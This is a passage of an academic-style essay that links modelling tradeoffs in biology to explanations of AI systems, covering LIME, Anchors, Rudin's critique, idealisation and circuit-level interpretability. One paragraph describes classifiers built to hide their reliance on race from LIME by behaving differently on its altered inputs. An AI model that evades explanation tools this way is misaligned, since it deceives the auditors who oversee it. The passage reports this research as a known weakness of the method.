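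5. Loosening the description reverses every step. It brings back the missing models and their populations, and lowers the precision.

Precision and the possible generality of a set of models therefore trade off strictly.

For actual generality, the argument fails at the third step, because there may be no real population with a growth rate of 1.59. Suppose five populations exist, with growth rates of 1.42, 1.495, 1.5, 1.505 and 1.58. The looser description covers all five and the tighter one covers three. If the populations at 1.42 and 1.58 die out, both descriptions cover the remaining three, so the tighter one is more precise and just as general. But tightening a description can never increase the number of populations it covers, since it adds no models, so this is an increase tradeoff. Whether it is also a Levins tradeoff depends on which populations exist. If there is only one, a perfectly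 precise description can cover it, so there is no Levins tradeoff.

For a single model, there is no tradeoff between the precision of its description and its generality. The model with a growth rate of exactly 1.5 applies to the same populations whether we describe it loosely or precisely. Making the description more precise only changes which other models also fit it.

The core of the proof is the familiar point that a more specific claim rules out more possibilities. The proof still answers Orzack because it rests on definitions, not on anyone's limitations. A modeller with unlimited memory and patience would face the same strict tradeoff, so Odenbaugh's reading cannot account for every tradeoff in modelling, even if it is right about what Levins meant. For explanations of AI systems, the result connects precision with scope, but it doesn't show that a faithful explanation has to be narrow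 or that a simple one has to be unfaithful.

### Cane toads and electrons

A proved tradeoff between precision and generality can mean a large loss of generality or none, depending on how much the targets vary. Matthewson and Weisberg compare cane toads with electrons. Every electron has the same mass, about 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, so a physicist can add more correct digits and still describe all of them. Cane toads differ from one another, so a more precise description covers fewer of them. If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 toads varied evenly in length from 9 to 15 centimetres, a description of 12 ± 3 centimetres would cover every toad, 12 ± 1 about 333, and 12.0 ± 0.1 about 33.

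The possible generality falls in both cases, because a more exact electron mass rules out more imaginary particles. That loss doesn't matter to someone who only wants to describe the particles that exist.

Modellers can reduce this loss of scope in two ways. One is to accept a looser fit. If a model has to match a toad's length to within 0.1 centimetres, tightening the description from 12 ± 1 to 12.0 ± 0.1 centimetres cuts the number of toads covered from about 367 to about 67, a loss of 82%. If a match to within 2 centimetres is good enough, the same change cuts it from 1,000 to about 700, a loss of 30%. But some of the toads now covered differ from the model's length by almost 2 centimetres. In the terms used for explanations, the modeller has kept more scope by giving up some faithfulness.

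The other way is to model fewer aspects of the target. Suppose that a tight description of length fits a third of the toads, a tight description of running speed also fits a third, and length and speed vary independently. A model of length alone then fits about 333 toads, while a model of both fits about 111. Each further aspect in which toads vary reduces the number that a precise model fits. Leaving out speed introduces no error about length, but the model doesn't cover speed.

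### What the proof holds fixed

The proof compares two descriptions of the same parameter in the same equation. Both descriptions use the same aspects and the same standard of fit, and the range of one lies inside the range of the other. Modellers often change several of these at once.

Suppose there are ten populations, one with a growth rate of 1.45 and nine with a growth rate of 2. The description "1.5 ± 0.1" covers one population, while "2.00 ± 0.01" is ten times as precise and covers nine. Switching from the first description to the second increases both precision and actual generality, which an increase tradeoff rules out. Both can increase because neither range lies inside the other. The increase tradeoff between precision and actual generality therefore disappears once modellers may change the centre of the range as well as its width.

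For possible generality, by contrast, the result depends on how one compares infinite sets. There are infinitely many numbers between 1.99 and 2.01, and just as many between 1.4 and 1.6, so counting possible growth rates doesn't show which description is more general. If "more general" means covering everything the other description covers and more, neither is more general. If it means covering a wider range of growth rates, the more precise description is always less general, wherever its range is centred, and the tradeoff stays strict.

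Switching equations is a bigger change. Orzack and Sober's longer equation describes crowded populations that the shorter one cannot match at any growth rate. A biologist might adopt it, measure *r* more finely, and so gain precision while covering more real populations. The proof does not rule this out, because it does not apply to equations that nobody has yet written down.

The proof still applies once a modeller has found the better equation and the better centre, because the only choice left is whether to narrow the new range further. If the populations vary as toads do, more precision will sooner or later mean that the model fits fewer of them. But the proof covers only modellers who have no other improvements left to make, and it cannot be used to determine whether they have reached that point.

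### The 1,000 kinds of prompt, classified

The definitions let us classify the conflict in the invented network. Rule A gives the network's answer on 900 kinds of prompt, rule B gives it on another 90, and the last 10 are exceptions.

| Qualities compared | Held fixed | Tradeoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity and scope (inputs) | No errors | Levins | One clause covers at most 900 kinds, and all 1,000 take 12 clauses |
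| Faithfulness and scope (inputs) | One clause | Levins | No single clause is right about all 1,000 kinds |
| Faithfulness and simplicity | All 1,000 kinds covered | Levins | One clause is right about at most 900 kinds |
| Precision and scope (inputs) | No errors, and each claim a narrowing of the last | Increase | Narrowing a claim never makes it true of more kinds |

Simplicity and scope do not show an increase tradeoff, since the person who missed rule B could improve both by replacing the ten exceptions with it. The tradeoff is strict among the best faithful explanations, which run from "A on its 900" through "A and B" to the full twelve clauses, but this is true of any frontier by definition. The substantive question is whether the frontier contains more than one explanation. Discovering the one-clause rule C would reduce it to one and eliminate the Levins tradeoffs in the table.

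Precision and scope conflict by the same reasoning as in the proof, with kinds of prompt in place of populations. "The network uses A, B or some other rule" is true of all 1,000 kinds, "it uses A or B" is true of 990, and "it uses A" is true of 900. Narrowing a claim can never increase the number of kinds it is true of, though the number stays the same if the narrowing only removes a rule that the network never uses. Finding rule C would not refute this tradeoff, but it would allow full precision with no loss of scope. If every kind of prompt follows C, the prompts are alike in the way electrons are, and the most precise claim, "it uses C", is true of them all.

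So only one conflict in the table, between precision and scope, follows from a general proof. The others depend on which explanations of this particular network exist.

A similar distinction applies to scope over models. "Rule A decides most answers" fits more possible networks than "rule A decides exactly these 900 answers". An engineer who has to approve one network loses nothing by choosing the second description. Its narrower scope matters when the developer retrains the network and wants to reuse the explanation.

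### From one tradeoff to many models

Levins and Weisberg wanted the tradeoff to justify working with several models. Weisberg wrote in 2007 that a theorist who wants a high degree of generality, accuracy, precision and simplicity will need more than one model. Goldsby (2013), in *The "Structure" of the "Strategy"*, observes that philosophers had examined whether the tradeoff exists but not how it is supposed to support this conclusion. Levins gave two separate arguments from the tradeoff to the use of many models, and Goldsby argues that a tradeoff between generality and precision cannot support one of them.

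The 1966 essay gives at least two reasons for having many models. Biologists want to understand, predict and modify nature, and a model that suits one of these goals may not suit another. They also want robust results, which require models that make different simplifying assumptions. The proved tradeoff fits the first reason fairly well, because a fishery manager may need "1.50 ± 0.01" for one lake while a theorist needs "1.5 ± 0.1" for a whole region. It gives little support to the second, because those two descriptions share an equation and every idealisation in it. Their agreement on a conclusion is therefore no evidence that the conclusion would survive a change in the idealisations. Defending several independently simplified models requires a different argument, such as Levins's original point that no person can follow a complete model.

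Matthewson's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Generality and the limits of model-based science*, argues that philosophers had largely ignored the systems being modelled, and that nobody can understand the tradeoffs in a field without looking at the systems it studies. It argues that the tradeoff between precision and generality holds in principle and is most severe where those systems are heterogeneous. It also adds a tradeoff between generality and causal detail.

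The second tradeoff depends on multiple realisability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same result. Matthewson argues that where a specific type of multiple realisability is present, any increase in the causal detail that a model represents will reduce its generality. In the earlier absolute-value example, one network might drop the minus sign while another squares the number and takes the square root. The explanation "it outputs the absolute value" is true of both, but an explanation that includes the steps in between is true of only one. If every network that computed absolute values dropped the minus sign, adding that detail would not reduce the explanation's actual generality.

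This is closer than precision to what a reader wants from an explanation of an AI system, because explanatory faithfulness, unlike behavioural faithfulness, requires an account of the mechanism. Scope still doesn't conflict with truth, since the shorter description is true of both networks and only leaves out how they work. How much scope is lost by including the mechanism is an empirical question. It depends on how similar the mechanisms are when different networks, or one network given different prompts, do the same thing.

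Matthewson concludes that sciences of heterogeneous things, with population biology as the main example, will often need several modelling approaches. Some philosophers had gone further and treated systematic tradeoffs as a mark of biology, on the grounds that evolved systems vary and the objects of physics do not. Gelfert (2013) disputes this in *Strategies of model-building in condensed matter physics*, pointing out that physicists who model solids and liquids also have to deal with individual systems that differ from one another. The objection does not undermine Matthewson's argument, which depends on variety among the targets rather than on which discipline studies them. It does show that electrons, which are all alike, are a favourable example even for physics.

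### Models that fit the available experiments

The proof and its extensions concern how a model relates to its target. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that this focus has led philosophers to neglect conflicts that come from limited data, instruments and mathematical tools. Levins's first objection to the brute-force model was that it had too many parameters to measure, yet measurement plays little part in the three strategies that followed. Rice therefore considers two practical aims. Modellers want parameters and predictions that they can derive from available experiments or compare with them, and models that they can use in many settings.

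These aims conflict because experiments take place in particular systems. Values measured in one population may be wrong for the next, or impossible to measure there. Ecologists also want to understand patterns that involve many species over decades or centuries, but the ecologist Stuart Pimm observed in 1991 that a ten-year study counted as long-term and would need at least four consecutive grants from the American National Science Foundation. Experiments usually covered a few square metres and rarely more than a few hectares. But quantities that apply everywhere are often impossible to measure. Fitness applies to every evolving population, yet biologists who study a real one usually substitute a proxy such as energy intake or the number of eggs fertilised.

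Rice classes this conflict as simple attenuation and illustrates it with three cases.

Kenneth Wilson gave up applicability in his 1994 work on bruchid beetles. The females lay eggs on seeds, and the larvae burrow in and feed for about 26 days. More eggs on a seed mean more offspring but also more competition for food, and biologists had proposed many formulas for how the benefit declines. Wilson ran eight laboratory experiments to choose between them, measuring, among other things, how crowding affects a beetle's weight when it emerges, how a female's weight affects the number of eggs she lays, and what she loses by reproducing. The resulting models are tied to data at many points, but the data come from one population of one species.

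R. A. Fisher made the opposite choice in 1930. He defined fitness as the per-head rate at which the carriers of a trait increase or decrease, and used this definition to derive a theorem about natural selection meant to apply to any population. He acknowledged that the theorem is exact only for idealised populations without chance fluctuations. He also expected that biologists would never have the figures needed to calculate the genetic changes under way in a real population, partly because each possible genetic type needs its own value and there are often more possible types than members of the population.

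In the remaining case, modellers get both. Some physicists describe materials at a scale between single particles and the whole object, using quantities that track how groups of particles vary together. These quantities are stable enough to measure by scattering light, X-rays or neutrons off the material, whereas many smaller-scale ones decay too fast. They also depend little on smaller-scale details, so the same model works for materials with quite different particles. Rice attributes this success to the materials and the instruments as much as to the modellers.

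The physicists' case rules out an increase tradeoff between fit to experiment and applicability. The evidence for attenuation is weaker, because three cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how often the two aims conflict, and no single counterexample can refute the claim that one aim "tends" to hinder the other. The reasons about place and scale are more convincing than the cases because they explain when to expect a conflict.

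Applicability in Rice's sense is also broader than generality in the 2009 proof, where Matthewson and Weisberg count a target only if the model fits it by the chosen standard. Scientists, for example, usefully apply the ideal gas law to gases that violate its assumptions. A model can therefore have wide applicability and little generality, and anyone who confuses the two will overestimate how many systems the model fits.

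When aims conflict in this way, modellers can build one model that favours a single aim, or a collection of models that serve different aims. Rice considers the objection that a good enough collection would remove the tradeoff, and replies that the tradeoff is the reason for having a collection. Here Rice moves from the claim that one aim hinders another to the stronger claim that no single model can maximise both, which the cases do not establish. But Rice does identify a real limit on what collections can do. A theory of evolution can include both Wilson's measurements on beetles and Fisher's theorem, which gives it one model with measured parameters and another that applies to every population. Combining them does not supply measurements for the populations Wilson did not study.

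## From 2016: explaining an opaque model by a simpler one

Population biologists study a simple model because the population itself is too complicated to follow. Computer scientists have used the same idea to explain AI systems. They fit a simpler model to a system's outputs and derive the explanation from that model. Two well-known methods of this kind are LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018).

### Levins's terms applied to AI

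When the target is an AI system, Levins's realism becomes faithfulness and his generality becomes scope. Simplicity was one reason his three qualities conflict, though it was not one of them. People who discuss explanations of AI usually list simplicity in place of precision, so an explanation that gains simplicity and scope by becoming vaguer can seem to have lost nothing.

Scope also usually means something different in explaining AI. Biologists want a model to apply to many populations, whereas here people often want an explanation to apply to many inputs of one system. The network's mechanisms for handling different inputs then correspond to the varied targets in the earlier proof. The more these mechanisms differ, the fewer inputs a detailed explanation can cover.

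Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, named three properties of explanations that come close to scope, faithfulness and simplicity. "Coverage" is how often people think they can predict the system's output, "precision" is how often those predictions are correct, and "effort" is the work of understanding and applying the explanation. "Precision" here measures behavioural faithfulness, not how definite a claim is, so "agreement" is a less confusing name for it.

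### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the system's outputs and never looks inside. To explain the output for one input, LIME follows these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or the patches of a photograph.
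2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. For a photograph, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the system on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original input.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close copies count most.
6. Show the reader which parts matter in the simple model, and how much.

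The formula for choosing the stand-in is:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input, f is the original system, and G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. L measures how badly a candidate g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For weighted sums, the error is:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of parts it still contains, and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is its weight, where D is the distance between the copy and the original.

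In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any stand-in with more than K parts. The user therefore fixes the simplicity, and LIME finds roughly the most faithful stand-in within that limit, rather than exchanging faithfulness for simplicity as the first formula appears to do. Scope has no separate term in the formula but depends on σ, because a larger σ gives distant copies more weight.

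Suppose a system reads "This film is not bad" and gives a 0.9 probability that the review is positive. LIME removes "not", "bad" or both.

| Version of the review | System's output | Weight | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This film is not bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "This film is not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "This film is bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "This film is" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The best weighted sum adds 0.5 if "not" is present and 0.3 if "bad" is present. Its error is 1 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.10. The best stand-in that uses only one word adds 0.7 if "not" is present and has an error of 0.175. Adding a term for when both words are present would halve the two-word stand-in's error to 0.05, but the result would no longer be a plain weighted sum.

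Weighted sums are popular stand-ins because they are easy to grasp. Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability* that the same change in an input always changes the output by the same amount, and that the contributions add up. He also observes that even these models become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, which is a good reason for a limit like K.

The same regularity can mislead readers. In the example, "bad" counts in favour of a positive review, which is true only next to "not". Adding "bad" to "This film is" lowers the system's output from 0.5 to 0.1. A reader who applies the explanation to another review will get the effect of "bad" backwards, and the explanation doesn't show where it stops being valid.

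Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, it may be impossible to describe what the system does in terms of the chosen parts. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why. Second, if the system's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggested estimating the weighted sum's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

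To test faithfulness, they trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them, which is evidence that it can find what a model uses. But these models were simple enough to understand without a simpler substitute.

In another experiment they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME's simpler model gave a false account of how a neural network calculates, but it still revealed that the classifier relied on snow.

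### Anchors

Two years later, in *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explanations with an explicit scope. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the system will rate it positive". Readers can see which inputs meet the conditions and know that the rule does not apply to the rest.

Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x. Its agreement, which the method calls precision, is the share of inputs meeting the conditions for which the system gives the same output as for x. Its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that meet the conditions. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that satisfy:

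P(agreement of A ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The authors set τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, so a rule must be shown, with 95% confidence, to agree with the system at least 95% of the time. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. After each addition it samples inputs that meet the conditions, runs the system on them and keeps the ten most promising rules.

*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) includes a rule of this kind from health records. If one field of the record has a particular value, the model predicts that the patient will die. The agreement is 0.96 and the coverage is 0.22. In 1,000 such records, about 220 would meet the condition, and the model would predict death for about 211 of them and survival for the other 9. The rule would not apply to the remaining 780.

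Suppose the model predicts death for 400 of the 1,000 patients. Dropping the condition gives a rule that covers everyone but agrees with the model only 40% of the time. Adding a second condition instead might leave 90 patients, with the model predicting death for all of them. That rule agrees with the model perfectly, but its coverage is only 0.09 and it has one more condition to remember.

For a single rule, simplicity and scope go together, because each further condition makes the rule longer and can only reduce its coverage. Faithfulness conflicts with both. Programmers rely on the link between length and coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard code for text looks for the shortest rule because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

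Rules that agree closely with a model can cover very few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model and three datasets on income, rearrest and loans. The rules agreed with the models 93% to nearly 100% of the time, but on average a single rule covered between 1% and 29% of the cases. When a simulated user applied LIME explanations to every case, the results matched the model's output only 66% to 81% of the time.

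In experiments with 26 students, those who had seen one LIME explanation of the income model offered predictions for 89% of new cases and were right on 68% of those. Those who had seen one anchor offered predictions for only 43% of cases but were always right. The LIME group thus predicted more of all cases correctly, about 61%, but also got about 28% wrong. After a second explanation, however, the anchor group's accuracy on the predictions it offered for the income model fell to 87%, slightly below the LIME group's 90%.

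Rules work worst near a decision boundary, where small changes to the input reverse the output. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and schooling, which made it complex and narrow. Astronomers met the same difficulty, and *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) warns that anchors near the boundary can become complex or cover very little.

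A reader can also combine rules. In the 2016 experiments, two well-chosen rules covered 65% of the inputs for a model of incomes and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions. In 2018, ten rules covered only about half of the inputs for the model of rearrests. How much a few rules can cover depends on how regular the model is.

### How reliable the two methods are now

Both methods are old by the standards of AI research, but scientists still use simpler models as stand-ins for opaque ones. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) list LIME among the methods that researchers routinely apply in fields from neuroscience to economics.

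The best-known tests of LIME's reliability are several years old. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a 2019 study in which the best method of this type agreed with the original model in about 85% of cases, while LIME often agreed in fewer. Other researchers found in 2019 that small changes to an input could greatly alter an explanation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that hid their most important feature from LIME. Because LIME's altered copies look unlike real inputs, a classifier can use race on real cases and an innocent feature on the copies. These results show what can go wrong, but they do not give a current error rate. LIME has no single error rate, because its fit depends on the system, the input and the width of the neighbourhood.

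An anchor includes an estimate of agreement, but the estimate holds only for inputs like those the method sampled. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method has to divide continuous quantities such as age into bands, needs a great deal of sampling, and may find no suitable rule if the required agreement is too high. Researchers are still working to make it faster. *MAnchors* (2025), for example, reuses earlier rules.

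A reliable explanation may still not help anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Explanations helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews, but not judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations added little to what readers could already see.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to stand-ins in principle. If a stand-in always agreed with the original model, she argues, nobody would need the original, because people could use the stand-in, which they understand. So anyone who still needs the original must have a stand-in that is sometimes wrong. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

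Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted much of this premise in 2016, when they wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. But the argument applies only to stand-ins that are simple and cover every input. "A on its 900", from the invented network, is never wrong about the inputs it covers, though the operator still needs the network for the other 100 kinds of prompt. The argument also leaves open whether a simple replacement exists. If none does, every simple stand-in with full scope will make errors. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 address how many.

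Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a stand-in can match a model's outputs but reach them in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a stand-in that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that does not. Rudin would call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions". In the terms used here, they can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

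Her remedy is to use models that people can understand from the start, and she calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth. That conflict concerns how accurately a system does its task, which is a separate question from how faithfully an explanation describes the system. Her evidence is good for tables of meaningful data. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that decades of work on simple models for images and language never matched the performance of large networks that learn their own features. Both can be right, because whether accuracy and interpretability conflict depends on the task. Where only an opaque network performs well enough, people still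 have to explain it.

### Stand-ins as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends stand-ins by comparing them with scientific models. He restates the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A stand-in does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It represents the original imperfectly.
3. If both of these are true, it probably does not provide much understanding.

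Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because many good scientific models would fail it. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its quantity n and temperature T, with R a constant. It falsely assumes that the molecules never interact. Biologists have used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. People learn something about gases and bats from these models, and the false assumptions help by removing complications that would hide the pattern.

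Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. It makes the explanation simple enough to follow. It marks unimportant features by setting their influence to zero, as when LIME greys out most of a photograph. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are the ones a rejected loan applicant can act on. Fleisher admits that an ordinary mistake can also make a model simpler, so these benefits are evidence, but not proof, that a falsehood is useful. He also admits that different methods often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may be rare. He concludes that nothing rules out simpler stand-in models in principle.

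Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but asks for tests of whether it matters. On the view of idealisation she adopts, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A physicist can check this for the ideal gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature the terms contribute almost nothing, and at high pressure the physicist knows to use a different law. She contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption shifted the blame from roads to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

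She describes several tests for a stand-in. One requires it to give the same output as the original on every input, which LIME does not require. Another removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the original's decision to stay the same. The one-word stand-in for the film review fails the second test. It treats "bad" as irrelevant, but removing that word lowers the system's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes its decision to negative. LIME gave "bad" zero weight because the limit on length left no room for it, not because the word was unimportant.

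A weaker version of either test has to hold only with some minimum probability. Anchors nearly builds this version of the second test into its search, since agreement measures how often the output stays the same when everything outside the rule changes. Sullivan doubts that probabilities are enough for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, though they may suit an engineer looking for faults.

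### When the distortion matters

An idealisation is safe for someone who knows what it distorts and that the distortion does not affect their question. Fleisher's examples from physics meet both conditions, and the wolf classifier meets them fairly well. Developers who see the snow highlighted know that the network does not compute a weighted sum. They only want to know whether the background influences the answer, and they can check by testing the network on a picture of a wolf on grass.

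"A everywhere" is a reasonable idealisation for estimating the invented network's typical behaviour, but it can be a poor one for assessing safety because it leaves out the prompts that produce the poison recipe. A LIME explanation of one harmless prompt is no better for this purpose, since the dangerous prompts may lie far outside the neighbourhood it covers.

Fleisher replies to doubts of this kind that scientists also know bats and the climate only through imperfect models. The comparison understates what engineers can do, since they can easily run a network on any input they choose and compare its output with the simpler model's. This makes it easier to establish that the simpler model is a good idealisation, so there is less excuse for not checking.

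The reader also needs to know that the explanation is an idealisation. Physics students learn where the gas law breaks down, but a loan applicant may take a bar chart of features literally. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that explanations can mislead unintentionally because of the method's limits, readers' biases and organisations' priorities. More faithful explanations do not automatically solve this. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and intelligible ones that are only loosely connected to the model.

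### From the model to the world

Many scientists train a network to predict something, explain the network with a simpler stand-in, and treat the explanation as a clue to how the world works. Oh and Jin argue that this last step does not follow, no matter how accurate the network is or how faithful the explanation.

One of their cases is a 2021 study of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, which distinguish left from right on the image. The explanations were faithful in this respect, because swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the two groups of images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.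 The explanations did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease, so researchers needed outside knowledge to do that.

Better testing would catch this error, but Oh and Jin argue that the gap remains even for a network that is right about every patient. Two such networks could reach the same answers by different steps, with only one network's steps matching the disease. Even perfect reliability and a perfectly faithful explanation would therefore not show which network has the right structure. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can supply hypotheses worth testing if other evidence supports them, but cannot establish how the phenomenon works. They support this modest use with the literature on idealisation, including Sullivan's work. Fleisher's defence still holds, because it concerned understanding of the model, but it cannot be extended to the world without further evidence.

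For a safety case the system itself is usually the subject, so this gap matters less. But the same reasoning applies to the stand-in, which could match a network on every input and still reach its outputs by different steps, as in the absolute-value example. Crook and colleagues accept that Rudin's doubts about faithfulness may hold for methods that see only inputs and outputs, but think that methods with access to a model's internals can do better. They cite Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who tested several techniques for highlighting the important regions of an image and found that only some were sensitive to the features that matter for the classification. Passing that test is not enough, because, as Rudin points out, knowing which part of an image a network uses does not explain how the network uses it.

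## From 2022: explaining the inner workings of small networks

To find out how a network uses its input, a researcher has to follow the calculation inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers first find a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, and then work out what each component contributes. They can check their account by changing numbers partway through the calculation and seeing whether the effect matches their prediction. They aim for explanatory faithfulness, whereas a stand-in model only has to match the network's outputs.

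### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head gives weight to some of the earlier words and copies information from them to a later position. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads carry out three steps:

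1. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for subject) reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. "Name mover heads" attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. If each head counts separately at each word position, that is 1.1% of the total.

They tested the circuit with a score F, the average amount by which the network rates the right name above the wrong one. F is 3.56 for the whole network. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences about three unrelated people.

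| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone score as well as the whole network? | It falls short by 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the score |
| Completeness | Do the circuit and the network still score alike after losing the same heads? | Gaps are small for random heads and for whole classes, but reach 3.09 for heads chosen by a search |
| Minimality | Does every head in the circuit make a difference, at least once certain others are gone? | Each changes the score by at least 1% of 3.56 |

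The completeness test is needed because a network can have backup components. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A cruder circuit without these backup heads was about as faithful, but random removals soon showed it was incomplete. The search for damaging removals found gaps of similar size in both circuits. A gap of 3.09 is most of the original score, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

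Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that "faithfulness" in this test is behavioural, since the test compares only outputs. Completeness comes closer to testing the steps of the computation, because two mechanisms that work differently are unlikely to fail in the same way under every kind of damage. But completeness conflicts with simplicity. Adding heads can make a circuit more complete but less minimal, and no circuit is guaranteed to pass all three tests.

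The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new sentences. If the network finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the network then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that some heads behaved on these sentences in ways their analysis didn't cover. Their account also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, though the network can't do the task at all when all but the first of those are disabled.

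The task remains a standard test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

After finding an important head, researchers still have to say what it responds to. Its activity consists of long lists of numbers, which they usually reduce to a few main patterns. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such reductions still describe the network on new inputs.

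Friedman and colleagues trained small networks on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, an attention head in the second layer has to find the most recent bracket still open. It does this by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one list for each position. The researchers found the few directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training strings, discarded the rest, and ran the network with the shortened lists.

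With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version diverged from it considerably. The four dimensions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth. The reduction discarded finer distinctions that the original network also used, because they accounted for little of the variation in the training strings.

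A different simplification erred in the other direction, making the network look more accurate than it was, which is the worse mistake for a safety case. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the position it weighted most heavily, the network behaved as before on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, however, the simplified version was slightly more accurate than the original.

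A similar gap appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps to copy names from earlier in the program. When this head was cut to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified network's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always make the match worse.

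In these experiments, simplifying the explanation narrowed its scope. The four-dimensional account of the bracket network is behaviourally faithful on familiar patterns but not on new ones. Unlike an anchor, it comes with no stated conditions for when it holds. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might close part of the gap. It might not close all of it, because a feature that varies little can still matter. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

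### Many explanations of one network

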